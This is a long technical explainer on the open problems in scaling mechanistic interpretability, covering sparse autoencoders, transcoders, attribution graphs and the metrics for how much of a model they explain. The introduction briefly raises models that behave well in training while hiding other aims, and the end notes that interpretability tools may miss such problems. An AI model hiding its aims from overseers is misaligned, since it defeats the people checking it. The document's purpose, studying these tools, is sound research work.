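# Open problems in scaling mechanistic interpretability to frontier models

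## What is mechanistic interpretability, and what makes a frontier model harder to study?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by finding the parts of its internal computation and working out how they interact. Developers choose a network's architecture, training data and training procedure, but not the algorithms that its parameters (often hundreds of billions of numbers adjusted during training) end up carrying out. Researchers have to recover those algorithms afterwards. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to turning a compiled program back into human-readable source code.

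*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. Researchers pursue this by breaking the network into simpler parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals. The definition covers goals of very different difficulty, since predicting behaviour on any input is much harder than suppressing one unwanted behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, lists the "ambitious" pursuit of complete understanding and the "pragmatic" pursuit of useful interventions as separate research programmes.

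Much of the interest in mechanistic interpretability comes from AI safety. Developers mostly judge a model by its outputs, and Barez and colleagues argue that output-based safety measures work poorly on a model that behaves well in training while pursuing some other aim. Examining a model's internals might reveal such a model, but they think it is still unclear whether current tools are good enough.

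### How a transformer processes text

Nearly every leading language model is a transformer, a design that dates from 2017. It predicts the next token of a text, a token being a word or a piece of one. The model starts by looking up a vector, that is, a list of numbers, for each token it has received. The length of these vectors is the model's width. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer makes two additions to the vector at every position, one from an attention block and one from an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron, and also known as a feed-forward block):

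x ← x + attention(x)

x ← x + MLP(x)

A token's vector at any depth is the sum of its starting vector and everything earlier layers have added to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and writes to it, and layers have no other way to pass information to each other. An activation is the list of numbers the network holds at one layer and one token while it processes a text.

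Attention moves information between tokens. Each attention block contains many heads, which work in parallel. For the token at position i, a head multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get a query qᵢ. For every token j up to and including i, it computes a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ in the same way, with other matrices. It then compares the query with the keys and mixes the values accordingly:

Aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ)

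output at i = W Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1 (real models also scale the scores first), and W is another learned matrix. Elhage and colleagues stressed that the computation splits into two separate parts. The queries and keys determine which tokens the head draws from, and the values and W determine what information it moves from those tokens.

The MLP block processes each token's vector separately, using units called neurons. A neuron takes the dot product of the vector with its input weights and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function, which in the plainest version replaces negative numbers with zero. It then multiplies its output weights by the function's output and adds the result to the residual stream. Each neuron therefore responds to one direction in activation space and writes along another. After the last layer, the model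 converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities.

### A finished explanation in a small model

Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLP blocks. In the two-layer models, they found a mechanism they named induction heads. Suppose a text contains the surname "Okonkwo", which the model receives as the tokens "Okon" and "kwo", and "Okon" appears again some pages later. A head in the first layer has copied information about the preceding token into each token's vector, so the vector at the first "kwo" records that "Okon" came before it. The query of a second-layer head at the new "Okon" matches that record, so the head attends to the old "kwo" and copies it, which raises the logit of "kwo" as the next token. The second head depends on what the first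 has written, so the mechanism needs two layers, and the researchers found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers.

This is a good explanation because it specifies the parts and what each does, researchers can check it against the weights, and it holds for repeated sequences in any prompt. A set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable piece of computation is called a circuit. Researchers later traced a larger circuit in GPT-2 small, a modest but real language model from OpenAI, in which a group of attention heads completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

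Elhage and colleagues had much less success with MLP blocks, which they called a major weakness of their work. They also wrote that they were still "a very long way" from fully reverse engineering large models such as GPT-3, which has 96 layers.

### Features and superposition

Some neurons in a model's MLP blocks stand for one thing, but many respond to several unrelated things, a property known as polysemanticity. This makes neurons poor units of explanation, and Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads are no better.

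Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input or the computation that the model represents, such as the text being in French or a bracket still being open. They usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that the activation extends further along this direction when the feature is more strongly present. The direction need not line up with any single neuron.

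Superposition is the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. For example, two dimensions could hold five features, each represented by an arrow from the same point, at 72 degrees from its neighbours. If one feature is active at strength 1, the reading along its own arrow is 1 and the reading along each neighbouring arrow is cos 72°, about 0.31, which a threshold can filter out. If the two features on either side of a third are both active at strength 1, the reading for the third is 0.62 although it is absent, and the readings for the two active features are only 0.19 each. This arrangement therefore works only when features rarely occur together.

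Superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions, works fairly well for text because many features rarely occur together. For example, few passages are both about chess and in Finnish. Large models also have enough dimensions for many feature directions to overlap only slightly. Two random directions in a 7,168-dimensional space typically have an overlap of about 0.01.

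Researchers observe polysemantic neurons, and superposition is a proposed reason for them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) says only that superposition "is thought to be" one reason.

### The sparse autoencoder

If the hypothesis is right, researchers have to find an unknown set of directions that outnumber the dimensions. They can't determine how much of each direction an activation contains from the activation alone, because infinitely many combinations add up to the same vector. To narrow down the combinations, they also assume sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active on any given token. Neuroscientists and statisticians had used the same idea for decades under the names sparse coding and dictionary learning.

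A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rebuilds an activation x from a few active units, its latents:

aᵢ = σ(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x ≈ x̂ = b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

Here b is a constant bias vector, d₁ to dₘ are the learned directions, and aᵢ is the value of latent i, which is zero or positive. To get aᵢ, the autoencoder takes the dot product of x with an input vector eᵢ, adds an offset cᵢ, and applies a function σ that sets anything below a threshold to zero. The number of latents, m, is usually many times the width of x. Training runs over a very large sample of the model's activations and adjusts all these quantities to minimise

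‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second term penalizes every active latent, with a weight λ that the researcher picks. The directions must have a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the latents' values and lengthening the directions. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents on each token.

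A higher λ leaves fewer latents active, which makes the activation easier to describe but the reconstruction worse. Researchers often measure the reconstruction error as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the squared error divided by the total variance of the activations. An FVU of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and 1 means it is no better than always guessing the average activation.

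The learned directions together form a feature dictionary. Researchers name each of its latents mostly by reading the passages that activate it most. Many papers, including Ameisen et al., call the latents "features". This can be a little misleading, because training rewards only good reconstruction from few latents, so a latent may not match anything the model uses.

### From parts to a computation

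An SAE describes the activation at one place in the network, but not how one activation leads to the next. A transcoder is a dictionary that predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input, using the same formula as an SAE but a different target. Researchers can then follow influence through its latents instead of the neurons. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer version, whose latents read at one layer and write to that layer and all later ones.

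A replacement model is the original model with its MLP blocks swapped for transcoders and its attention blocks left in place. Small errors compound from layer to layer, so its outputs drift from the original's. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local version, which adds back the exact reconstruction error at every layer and token and freezes the attention weights at the values the original model produced on that prompt. The local version gives the same output as the original by construction, but it may compute that output differently, so they also change the values of latents and check whether the original model responds as predicted. Researchers call this agreement under intervention faithfulness. Ameisen and colleagues found the local version broadly faithful, with some deviations.

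An attribution graph shows which latents influenced other latents and the output on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer test model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through latents that promote the word's first letter, and the paths meet at latents that promote "DAG". The word "National" has little influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it affected the output by changing where the model attended, which their method cannot explain because it freezes the attention weights.

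Some nodes in such a graph are error nodes, each representing the reconstruction error at one layer and one token. An error node has arrows going out, because the error affects later latents, but it has no arrows coming in and no interpretation. The graph therefore shows that something at that layer and token mattered, but not what it was or where it came from.

### Two meanings of scaling

When researchers write that a method scales, they can mean that it runs on a large model or that the explanation it produces covers much of what the model does. These are very different achievements, and the first has come much sooner.

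Researchers have already run interpretability methods on large models. Barez and colleagues date the use of SAEs on models with billions of parameters to mid-2024. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 30 million latents on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. The limits on running these methods at scale are engineering and money.

Coverage, meaning how much of a model's behaviour a method explains, is a separate problem. Even on the 18-layer test model, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts. The researchers had made the test harder by leaving out the prompts on which the original was most confident, but the model was not large. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced the general release of its circuit-tracing software, describes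 attribution graphs as "(partially)" revealing the steps behind an output. A method can thus run on a frontier model and find thousands of latents that people find readable, yet leave most of the model's behaviour unexplained. Coverage matters most under the definition that Sharkey and colleagues propose, because that definition includes prediction on arbitrary inputs.

### A frontier model in numbers

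A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, usually very large and built by a leading laboratory. DeepSeek-V3 is a useful example of how size affects the methods above. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it in December 2024 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, and published its configuration in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Newer models have overtaken it, but its design is still close to current practice.

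DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. Most of its layers replace the single MLP block with many smaller ones, called experts. One of them, the shared expert, processes every token. To choose among the others, a router takes the dot product of the token's vector with a learned vector for each expert, converts the results into scores between 0 and 1, and selects the experts with the highest scores. The layer then adds their outputs, weighted by score, to the shared expert's output.

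| Quantity | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|
| Layers | 61, of which 58 are MoE layers |
| Width | 7,168 |
| Parameters | 671 billion, about 37 billion active per token |
| Experts per MoE layer | 256 routed, 1 shared |
| Routed experts active per token | 8 |
| Neurons per expert | 2,048 |
| Attention heads | 128 per layer, 7,808 in all |
| Neurons in the MoE layers | about 30.5 million, of which 1.07 million active per token |

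The last row follows from the ones above it. A single MoE layer has 257 × 2,048 = 526,336 neurons, which is 73 times the model's width, whereas Elhage and colleagues gave four times as typical in 2021. Only nine experts run on any one token, with 18,432 neurons between them, or about 2.6 times the width, so the layer is not unusually large for a single token. But an explanation of the whole layer has to cover far more neurons, because the set of active experts changes from token to token. There is also less evidence about what each routed expert does, because it processes on average only one token in 32. By the published sizes, the experts hold about 98% of the model's parameters.

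The model's depth and the length of its inputs also make it harder to study. An induction head needs two layers, but a computation in this model can pass through 61, each with 128 heads. The model accepts texts of up to 128,000 tokens, and Ameisen and colleagues found that even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges.

Some newer models keep this shape. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a South Korean model, released in August 2026, that has 688 billion parameters and the same number of layers, the same width, and the same number and size of experts. Others are much larger. The largest Chinese models had reached 1.6 trillion parameters by the summer of 2026, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*, and Moonshot passed them in July with Kimi K3. The technical report *Kimi K3* (2026) gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion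 parameters, with 104 billion parameters and 16 of 896 routed experts active per token.

Kimi K3 also departs from the textbook design. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka describes 93 layers and "attention residuals", connections that let a layer weigh the contributions of earlier layers, which an ordinary transformer just adds up. Much of the method described above relies on that plain running sum, which no longer quite holds in such a model, so interpretability tools will need some changes to work on it.

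Outsiders cannot do even this arithmetic for the leading closed models. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers on what they disclose, gave Google, OpenAI, xAI, Amazon, Mistral and Midjourney no points on its indicators for information about the model itself, which include size and architecture. Anthropic is not among the six.

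## How much of a language model do current methods explain?

Published estimates range from 10% to 99.96%, mostly because researchers measure different things. Some measure how closely a dictionary reconstructs the model's activations, and others measure how well the model still predicts text when the reconstructions replace those activations. For attribution graphs, researchers usually report the share of traced influence that does not pass through error nodes and the share of prompts on which they felt they had learned something.

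### Variance explained

The commonest measure is the FVU, or its complement, variance explained, which is 1 − FVU. In symbols,

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average activation and E is the average over many tokens. Even the FVU has a rival definition: some widely used software has computed the ratio separately for each token and then averaged the ratios, which gives more weight to tokens whose activations lie close to the average.

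In 2024 Anthropic trained SAEs of three sizes on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then its mid-sized commercial model, and each explained at least 65% of the variance. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, list that figure beside one for Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model from the same year. There, Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the dictionaries available for one layer:

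FVU ≈ 0.186 + 2.708 m^(−0.317)

where m is the number of latents. By this formula a dictionary with 16,384 latents leaves about 31% of the variance unexplained, and one with a million leaves about 22%. The constant suggests that some error would remain at any size, but it is an extrapolation beyond the sizes anyone measured, and why error persists is a separate problem.

Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised transcoder reconstruction error of about 11.5% on their 18-layer test model and 21.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The error was higher on Haiku even though its transcoder had three times as many latents (30 million against 10 million) and used more of them on each token (235 against 88). This is the closest to a like-for-like comparison across model sizes here. The 21.7% does not show progress over Claude 3 Sonnet's 35%, because the transcoder reconstructs the outputs of MLP blocks, averaged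 over all layers, while the Sonnet dictionaries reconstruct the residual stream at a single layer.

### When one direction holds almost all the variance

Variance is a sum of squared distances, so if activations vary enormously along one direction, a dictionary can get a very low fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by reconstructing that direction and little else. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that this happens in many language models.

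The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions of the activation vector at a few tokens, often the first token of the text. MLP blocks in the early layers produce them, and they make certain tokens attract attention largely regardless of the text's content. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten open models. In those layers, the first principal component (PC1), the direction with the most variance, accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the total variance.

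The correction takes a few lines. Let w be PC1's share of the variance. The error x − x̂ splits into a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it, and by Pythagoras' theorem the squares of the two parts add up to the square of the whole. The variance splits in the same way, into shares of w and 1 − w. Dividing each part of the error by its own part of the variance gives two scores, FVU(PC1) and FVU(content), and the reported score is their weighted average:

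FVU(total) = w · FVU(PC1) + (1 − w) · FVU(content)

Dictionaries rebuild PC1 almost perfectly. In these experiments the error along it made up less than 0.3% of all the error, so the first term nearly vanishes, leaving

FVU(content) ≈ FVU(total) / (1 − w)

Delisle and Tan also measured both scores directly in nine models, and the formula was right to within 0.2%.

The effect is largest in Qwen-2.5-7B, where the dictionaries explain 99.96% of the variance but leave 33.0% of the content variance unexplained. The reported error therefore understates the content error by a factor of about 890, which implies that w is about 99.89%. A dictionary that reconstructed only PC1, but did so exactly, would already explain 99.89% of the variance.

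The 33% comes from small dictionaries, with four latents per activation dimension and 64 active on each token, and a larger dictionary would presumably lower it. The factor of 890 comes from the model's activations, so it applies to any dictionary that reconstructs PC1 well.

PC1 also makes rankings of latents less reliable. Researchers often rank latents by how much the model's predictions worsen when they set each one to zero. Of the 50 top-ranked latents in GPT-2, an average of 47 had no match in a second dictionary trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents. This happens because many different sets of latents can add up to the same PC1 component, with their parts in other directions cancelling out, and each training run produces a different set. Zeroing one latent breaks the cancellation and makes the predictions much worse, so a latent can rank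 high even though it is specific to one training run.

Delisle and Tan's remedy, which they call bypass, is to subtract the PC1 component from every activation, train the SAE on what is left, and add the exact component back before passing the reconstruction to the model. In the affected models, the share of top-50 latents that reappeared in another training run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Content error fell by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, which would bring the 33% down to about 22%, and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models. Part of the reason is that an ordinary dictionary can use about 63 of its 64 active latents to represent PC1 on a token with a massive activation, and bypass frees those latents to represent the rest of the activation.

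Researchers can get most of bypass's benefit for the ranking by keeping the old dictionary and removing the latents that point partly along PC1, which are at most 4% of the total. But neither fix made the latents reliable for controlling the model's behaviour. Delisle and Tan changed the values of five of the top 50 latents to switch the model's preferred verb between "is" and "are". This never worked with the ordinary dictionaries in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. With bypass, it worked in 7.1%, 37.5% and 2.0% of cases respectively. In Gemma-2-2B, which barely has the problem, it worked about 64% of the time with or without bypass.

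How much the flaw affects dictionaries in use depends on how their developers prepared the activations. In the median dictionary of Gemma Scope 2, Google's second public collection, the content error is 2.1 times the reported total. For Qwen Scope, a collection for the Qwen models, it is 98.8 times. Qwen Scope's developers left out tokens with extreme activations during training, and when Delisle and Tan left out about 0.8% of activations in the same way, the two errors were almost equal. For OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, the ratio of content error to reported total is 1.03 on activations rescaled token by token, as in their training, and 10.9 on the original activations. A score could be off by a few per cent or by a factor of a hundred if it is published without w or without a description of the tokens and scaling used.

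### What variance leaves out

Correcting for PC1 fixes the largest distortion, but FVU still weights each direction by how much it varies, and a direction that varies little may have a large effect on the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Gurnee and colleagues that isolated a small component of a model's internal representation of a concept, made from the directions that most affect which words the model produces. The component held a median of 6% to 7% of the representation's variance. Swapping it for the matching component from a second concept put the second concept among the model's top five answers on 59% of trials, while swapping everything else did so on 5%. A dictionary could therefore explain 93% of the variance and miss that component entirely. This is a single report on closed models, and Shi and colleagues found no replication.

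A good FVU is also weak evidence that a dictionary has found the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions and trained dictionaries with exactly 3,200 latents. Two common designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the directions, while another design recovered 99.9% of them. The test shows that a dictionary can explain most of the variance without finding the right directions. It doesn't show how often this happens in a language model, because the artificial features were independent of each other and real ones surely are not.

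### The cost in predictions

A more direct test is to put the reconstruction in place of the real activation, run the remaining layers on it, and see how much worse the model gets at predicting text. Researchers measure this with the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Papers often convert the rise in loss into a percentage called loss recovered:

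loss recovered = 1 − (L_dictionary − L_original) / (L_ablated − L_original)

L_ablated is the loss after researchers remove the activation, either by setting it to zero or by replacing it with its average. Suppose the original model has a loss of 2.0 and the dictionary raises it to 2.26. If setting the activation to zero raises the loss to 12, loss recovered is 97.4%. If replacing the activation with its average raises the loss to only 7, the same dictionary scores 94.8%. Shi and colleagues warn that scores from the two baselines are not comparable.

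The bigger problem is that 97% makes the result sound better than it is. The baseline is a model whose residual stream has been zeroed halfway through, which is close to useless, so almost anything does well by comparison. The score is also linear in loss, but loss falls very slowly as developers spend more on training, and the last few tenths are the most expensive. A rise from 2.0 to 2.26 may therefore undo most of the improvement from that spending.

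Converting the rise into training compute makes this visible. Loss follows a roughly predictable curve as compute grows, something like

L(c) = L_min + a · c^(−b)

where c is the compute as a fraction of what the original model had. One can then ask which c gives the same loss as the model with the dictionary in it. To continue the invented example, take L_min = 1, a = 1 and b = 0.1. The original model (c = 1) has a loss of 2.0, and a model with a tenth of the compute has a loss of 1 + 0.1^(−0.1), or 2.26. The dictionary that recovered 97.4% of the loss has thrown away the equivalent of 90% of the training compute.

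In 2024 OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations at one place in the network with the output of a single sparse autoencoder. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute, a result quoted in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025). Studying a circuit requires replacing activations at many layers, and the losses in performance then build up.

The 10% figure compares overall skill at prediction, not how much of GPT-4's knowledge the dictionary holds. GPT-4 with the dictionary inserted probably fails in different places from an intact smaller model with the same loss. The conversion also requires losses for smaller models of the same family, which outsiders do not have for closed models, and the curve through them is hard to fit precisely. The result depends on where the dictionary is inserted. Replacing the output of one attention block usually raises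 the loss a little, replacing an MLP block's output raises it more, and replacing the residual stream raises it most. Like every measure of reconstruction, this one ignores how easy the features are to interpret, so the model's raw neurons would score 100%.

### Scores for attribution graphs

Loss and variance both concern activations at one place. Ameisen and colleagues defined two scores for attribution graphs, which describe how one activation leads to another. To compute either score, they first take the absolute value of each arrow's weight, then rescale the arrows into each node so that their weights add up to 1.

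If we walk backwards from the output, choosing each arrow with a probability equal to its weight, we must end at a prompt token or an error node, since only those have no arrows coming in. The replacement score is the probability of ending at a token, which is also the share of the total path strength that never touches an error node. The completeness score is more lenient. It is the average share of each node's incoming weight that comes from non-error nodes, with more influential nodes counting for more.

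Suppose a graph has one latent between the prompt and the output. The output gets 80% of its input from the latent and 20% from an error node, and the latent gets 75% of its input from the prompt and 25% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. The completeness score gives the output a weight of 1 and the latent a weight of 0.8, so it is (0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75) / 1.8, or about 0.78.

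On the 18-layer model, the cross-layer transcoder with 10 million latents had an average replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. Ordinary transcoders with the same total number of latents had 0.37 and 0.78. So the cross-layer version looks far better on replacement and about the same on completeness.

Path length accounts for most of this. The average path from prompt to output has 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graphs and 3.7 in the others, and each step is another chance to hit an error. If each step's probability of avoiding error equaled the completeness score, the expected replacement scores would be about 0.60 (0.80^2.3) and 0.40 (0.78^3.7), close to the measured scores. Shorter paths are an improvement only if the model takes them too, and Ameisen and colleagues give an example where it may not. For a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for Copenhagen's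 country, ordinary transcoders show "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" latents reinforcing each other over several layers, a sequence that the cross-layer graph collapses. If the original model does work through those layers, the cross-layer graph is less faithful despite its higher replacement score.

These scores also describe the full graph, which researchers prune before reading. For one prompt that asked for an acronym, a graph of 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. Default pruning cut it to 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and further pruning to 27 nodes lowered the score to 0.58. The simplified diagrams in publications leave out still more, and Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score them. Even a graph with a perfect score would not explain the attention weights, which the method holds fixed.

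### How often researchers learn something

Next-token agreement is a stricter test than either graph score, because one bad error anywhere can change the output. The replacement model's 50% agreement is for the 18-layer model, not Claude 3.5 Haiku. The best-known figure for Haiku is the share of prompts on which attribution graphs gave researchers "satisfying insight", which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* as about a quarter of those they tried.

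The one-quarter figure is the share of prompts on which the researchers could explain something interesting, not the share of the model they explained. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, and they call the share hard to quantify. Even on the successful prompts, they say, they describe only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work.

Ameisen and colleagues studied a model's refusal of a request for malware written in scrambled spelling and capitals. They couldn't trace where the refusal came from because almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. Lindsey and colleagues found latents for a planned rhyme word in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, they could not tell whether the model had failed to plan ahead or the dictionary had no latent for the word it had planned.

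They conclude that searching a model with these methods and finding nothing wrong would be only modest evidence that the model was safe, because the methods would have a good chance of missing a problem.

### Why no single percentage is possible

| What researchers measured | Share of what | Result | Model and year of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by an SAE | Variance of the residual stream at one layer | At least 65% | Claude 3 Sonnet, 2024 |
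| Compute-equivalent of the model with an SAE in it | The original model's training compute | 10% | GPT-4, 2024 |
| Reconstruction error of a cross-layer transcoder | Normalised error on MLP outputs, averaged over layers | 21.7% | Claude 3.5 Haiku, 2025 |
| Next-token agreement of the replacement model | Hard test prompts | About 50% | 18-layer test model, 2025 |
| Replacement score | Strength of paths from prompt to output | 0.61 | 18-layer test model, 2025 |
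| Completeness score | Incoming influence, weighted by node | 0.80 | 18-layer test model, 2025 |
| Satisfying insight | Prompts the researchers tried | About a quarter | Claude 3.5 Haiku, 2025 |
| Content variance explained by a small SAE | Variance outside PC1 at one layer | 67% | Qwen-2.5-7B, 2026 |

Shi and colleagues point out that shares of activation variance, weighted paths and judged prompts measure different things, so the numbers cannot be converted into each other. Averaging the column, or multiplying 65% by 0.61, therefore does not measure coverage. A small reconstruction error can affect every important path through a graph, while a large one can have almost no effect on the model's output if it lies along a direction that later layers ignore. No one knows what fraction of the path strength a person has to account for to understand the model's behavior on a prompt.

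Scores on the same measure can be compared if the model, layer, baseline and treatment of extreme tokens stay the same. Delisle and Tan's before-and-after results meet these conditions, as does the comparison of cross-layer with ordinary transcoders. Different companies' headline figures can't be compared with each other in this way. Outsiders also can't rerun most of them, because they come from the companies' own reports on closed models. Of the figures in Shi and colleagues' table, only the curve for Gemma 2 9B has been peer reviewed. The table is from 2026, but its newest commercial model is Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

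## Why do feature dictionaries leave part of the activations unexplained?

Adding latents to a dictionary lowers its reconstruction error, but the gains shrink quickly. In the curve fitted for Gemma 2 9B, the unexplained share of the variance is a constant 18.6% plus a term that halves only when the number of latents grows about ninefold. On that curve, a dictionary with 47 million latents would still leave 19.6% of the variance unexplained.

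Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) had already found in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that a power law plus a constant fitted the error best. They guessed that activations contain a component without sparse structure, similar to random noise. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted the Gemma curve and then studied the unexplained part of the activations, nicknamed "dark matter".

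### How much of the error is predictable

For their main measurements, Engels and colleagues used 329 public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 tokens of each, because early tokens are easier to reconstruct. This left about 247,000 activations, of which they used 150,000 for fitting and the rest for testing.

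The error on one token is the vector e = x − x̂. The researchers used linear regression to look for a matrix B that predicts this vector from the activation, and separately for a vector a that predicts its squared length:

e ≈ Bx

‖e‖² ≈ a · x

Both regressions partly predicted the error from the activation x, so the error is not just noise unrelated to the activation. The linear prediction a · x typically explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's size, though it did worse in the first and last few layers. Bx explained 15% to 72% of the variation in the error vector, with lower scores for dictionaries that had more latents or more of them active on each token.

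Subtracting the prediction leaves a remainder, r = e − Bx. In the middle layers, r stayed about the same size across dictionaries of very different sizes when the number of active latents per token was held fixed, so extra latents reduced only the predictable part, Bx. In some other layers, r also shrank slightly. Large and small dictionaries had high error on the same tokens, so multiplying a small dictionary's error on each token by a constant gave a good estimate of a large one's.

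To see whether the two parts differ in kind, the researchers trained a new dictionary on each. The dictionary trained on r left 59% of r's variance unexplained, while the one trained on Bx left 54% of Bx's. The latents from r also scored about five percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. Both results fit the idea that r contains fewer ordinary features, but the gaps are small.

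The paper's estimate that about half of the error vector is predictable is also rough. Shi and colleagues note that the score is an average that gives every coordinate of the vector equal weight, regardless of its variance. They add that r may still contain ordinary features, because it is only what one linear map failed to predict.

### Features the dictionary has not learned

Engels and colleagues proposed a simple model of the reconstruction error. In their model, an activation is the sum of many sparse features and a dense component, which is present on most tokens and spread over too many directions for a sparse dictionary to represent. A dictionary with m latents learns the m most common features, with some mistakes. The error then consists of the features the dictionary has not learned, the dense component, and the mistakes in the features it has learned.

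They tested whether regression can separate these sources by using a dictionary's own reconstructions as stand-in activations, since the features in them are known. They added noise to the stand-in activations to imitate a dense component, and to the dictionary's output to imitate mistakes. The regression's estimates correlated with these two kinds of noise at 0.98 and 0.90, respectively. The researchers therefore suggest that Bx consists mostly of unlearned features and the dense component, and r mostly of mistakes. The same check failed on sums of random directions, so the method depends on real features being arranged somewhat like the learned ones.

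Unlearned features can explain the part of the error that shrinks as the dictionary grows. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) starts with a case in which every feature is a single direction that is either on or off. The best dictionary with N latents then learns the N most common features. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), the features left out contribute an error proportional to N^(−α). This error approaches zero as N grows, so rare features alone would not produce a permanent floor, but they could still produce most of the error at any dictionary size that is practical to train.

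### Curved features

Some features lie along curves or surfaces in activation space, called feature manifolds, rather than along single directions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that differed only in an age, a temperature, a colour or a day of the week. The activations lay along smooth curves and surfaces, with neighbouring values next to each other. Moving an activation along such a curve changed the model's output smoothly, for example when it moved from the centre of the activations for "Wednesday" tokens to the centre of those for "Thursday" tokens.

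A circle shows what a dictionary does with one. Suppose a feature always lies somewhere on a circle of radius 1, the dictionary has n directions spaced evenly around it, and only one latent may be active. If the nearest direction is at an angle δ from the point, the best value for that latent is cos δ, and the squared length it misses is sin² δ. Averaged over the whole circle, the missed share is

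½ · (1 − sin(2π/n) / (2π/n))

The unexplained share falls from 18% with 4 directions to 5% with 8, 1.3% with 16 and 0.3% with 32. Each extra latent refines the description of the same feature, so with 16 directions, a person reading the dictionary would find 16 latents where the model has one feature.

Whether training uses latents this way depends on how much error they could remove elsewhere. Suppose the circular feature is present on one token in ten. Going from 8 directions to 16 lowers the average error by 0.0037, or about 0.00046 for each of the eight new latents. A latent that captures an on-off feature of the same length lowers the error by that feature's frequency. Refining the circle is therefore the better use of a latent unless some unlearned feature occurs more often than about once in 2,200 tokens. For the step from 16 directions to 32, the threshold is about once in 17,000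 tokens, so new latents soon reduce the error more by capturing other features.

Michaud and colleagues work out the general case. Let nᵢ be the number of latents assigned to feature i, pᵢ its frequency, and suppose the loss on a feature falls as nᵢ^(−β). Training then minimises

Σᵢ pᵢ nᵢ^(−β), subject to Σᵢ nᵢ = N

If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), and the share of latents that find a new feature falls towards zero. In one simulation, all the features were on-off except a single curved one with a small β. That feature took up so many latents that a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

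The paper leaves open whether real dictionaries are in this state, because nobody knows α or β for a real model. It estimates α at about 0.5 to 0.7 from how often latents are active in two Gemma dictionaries, but this estimate does little to settle the question. The measured exponents were 0.57 and 0.74, and the exponent in the paper's formula is 1 + α, which would make α negative.

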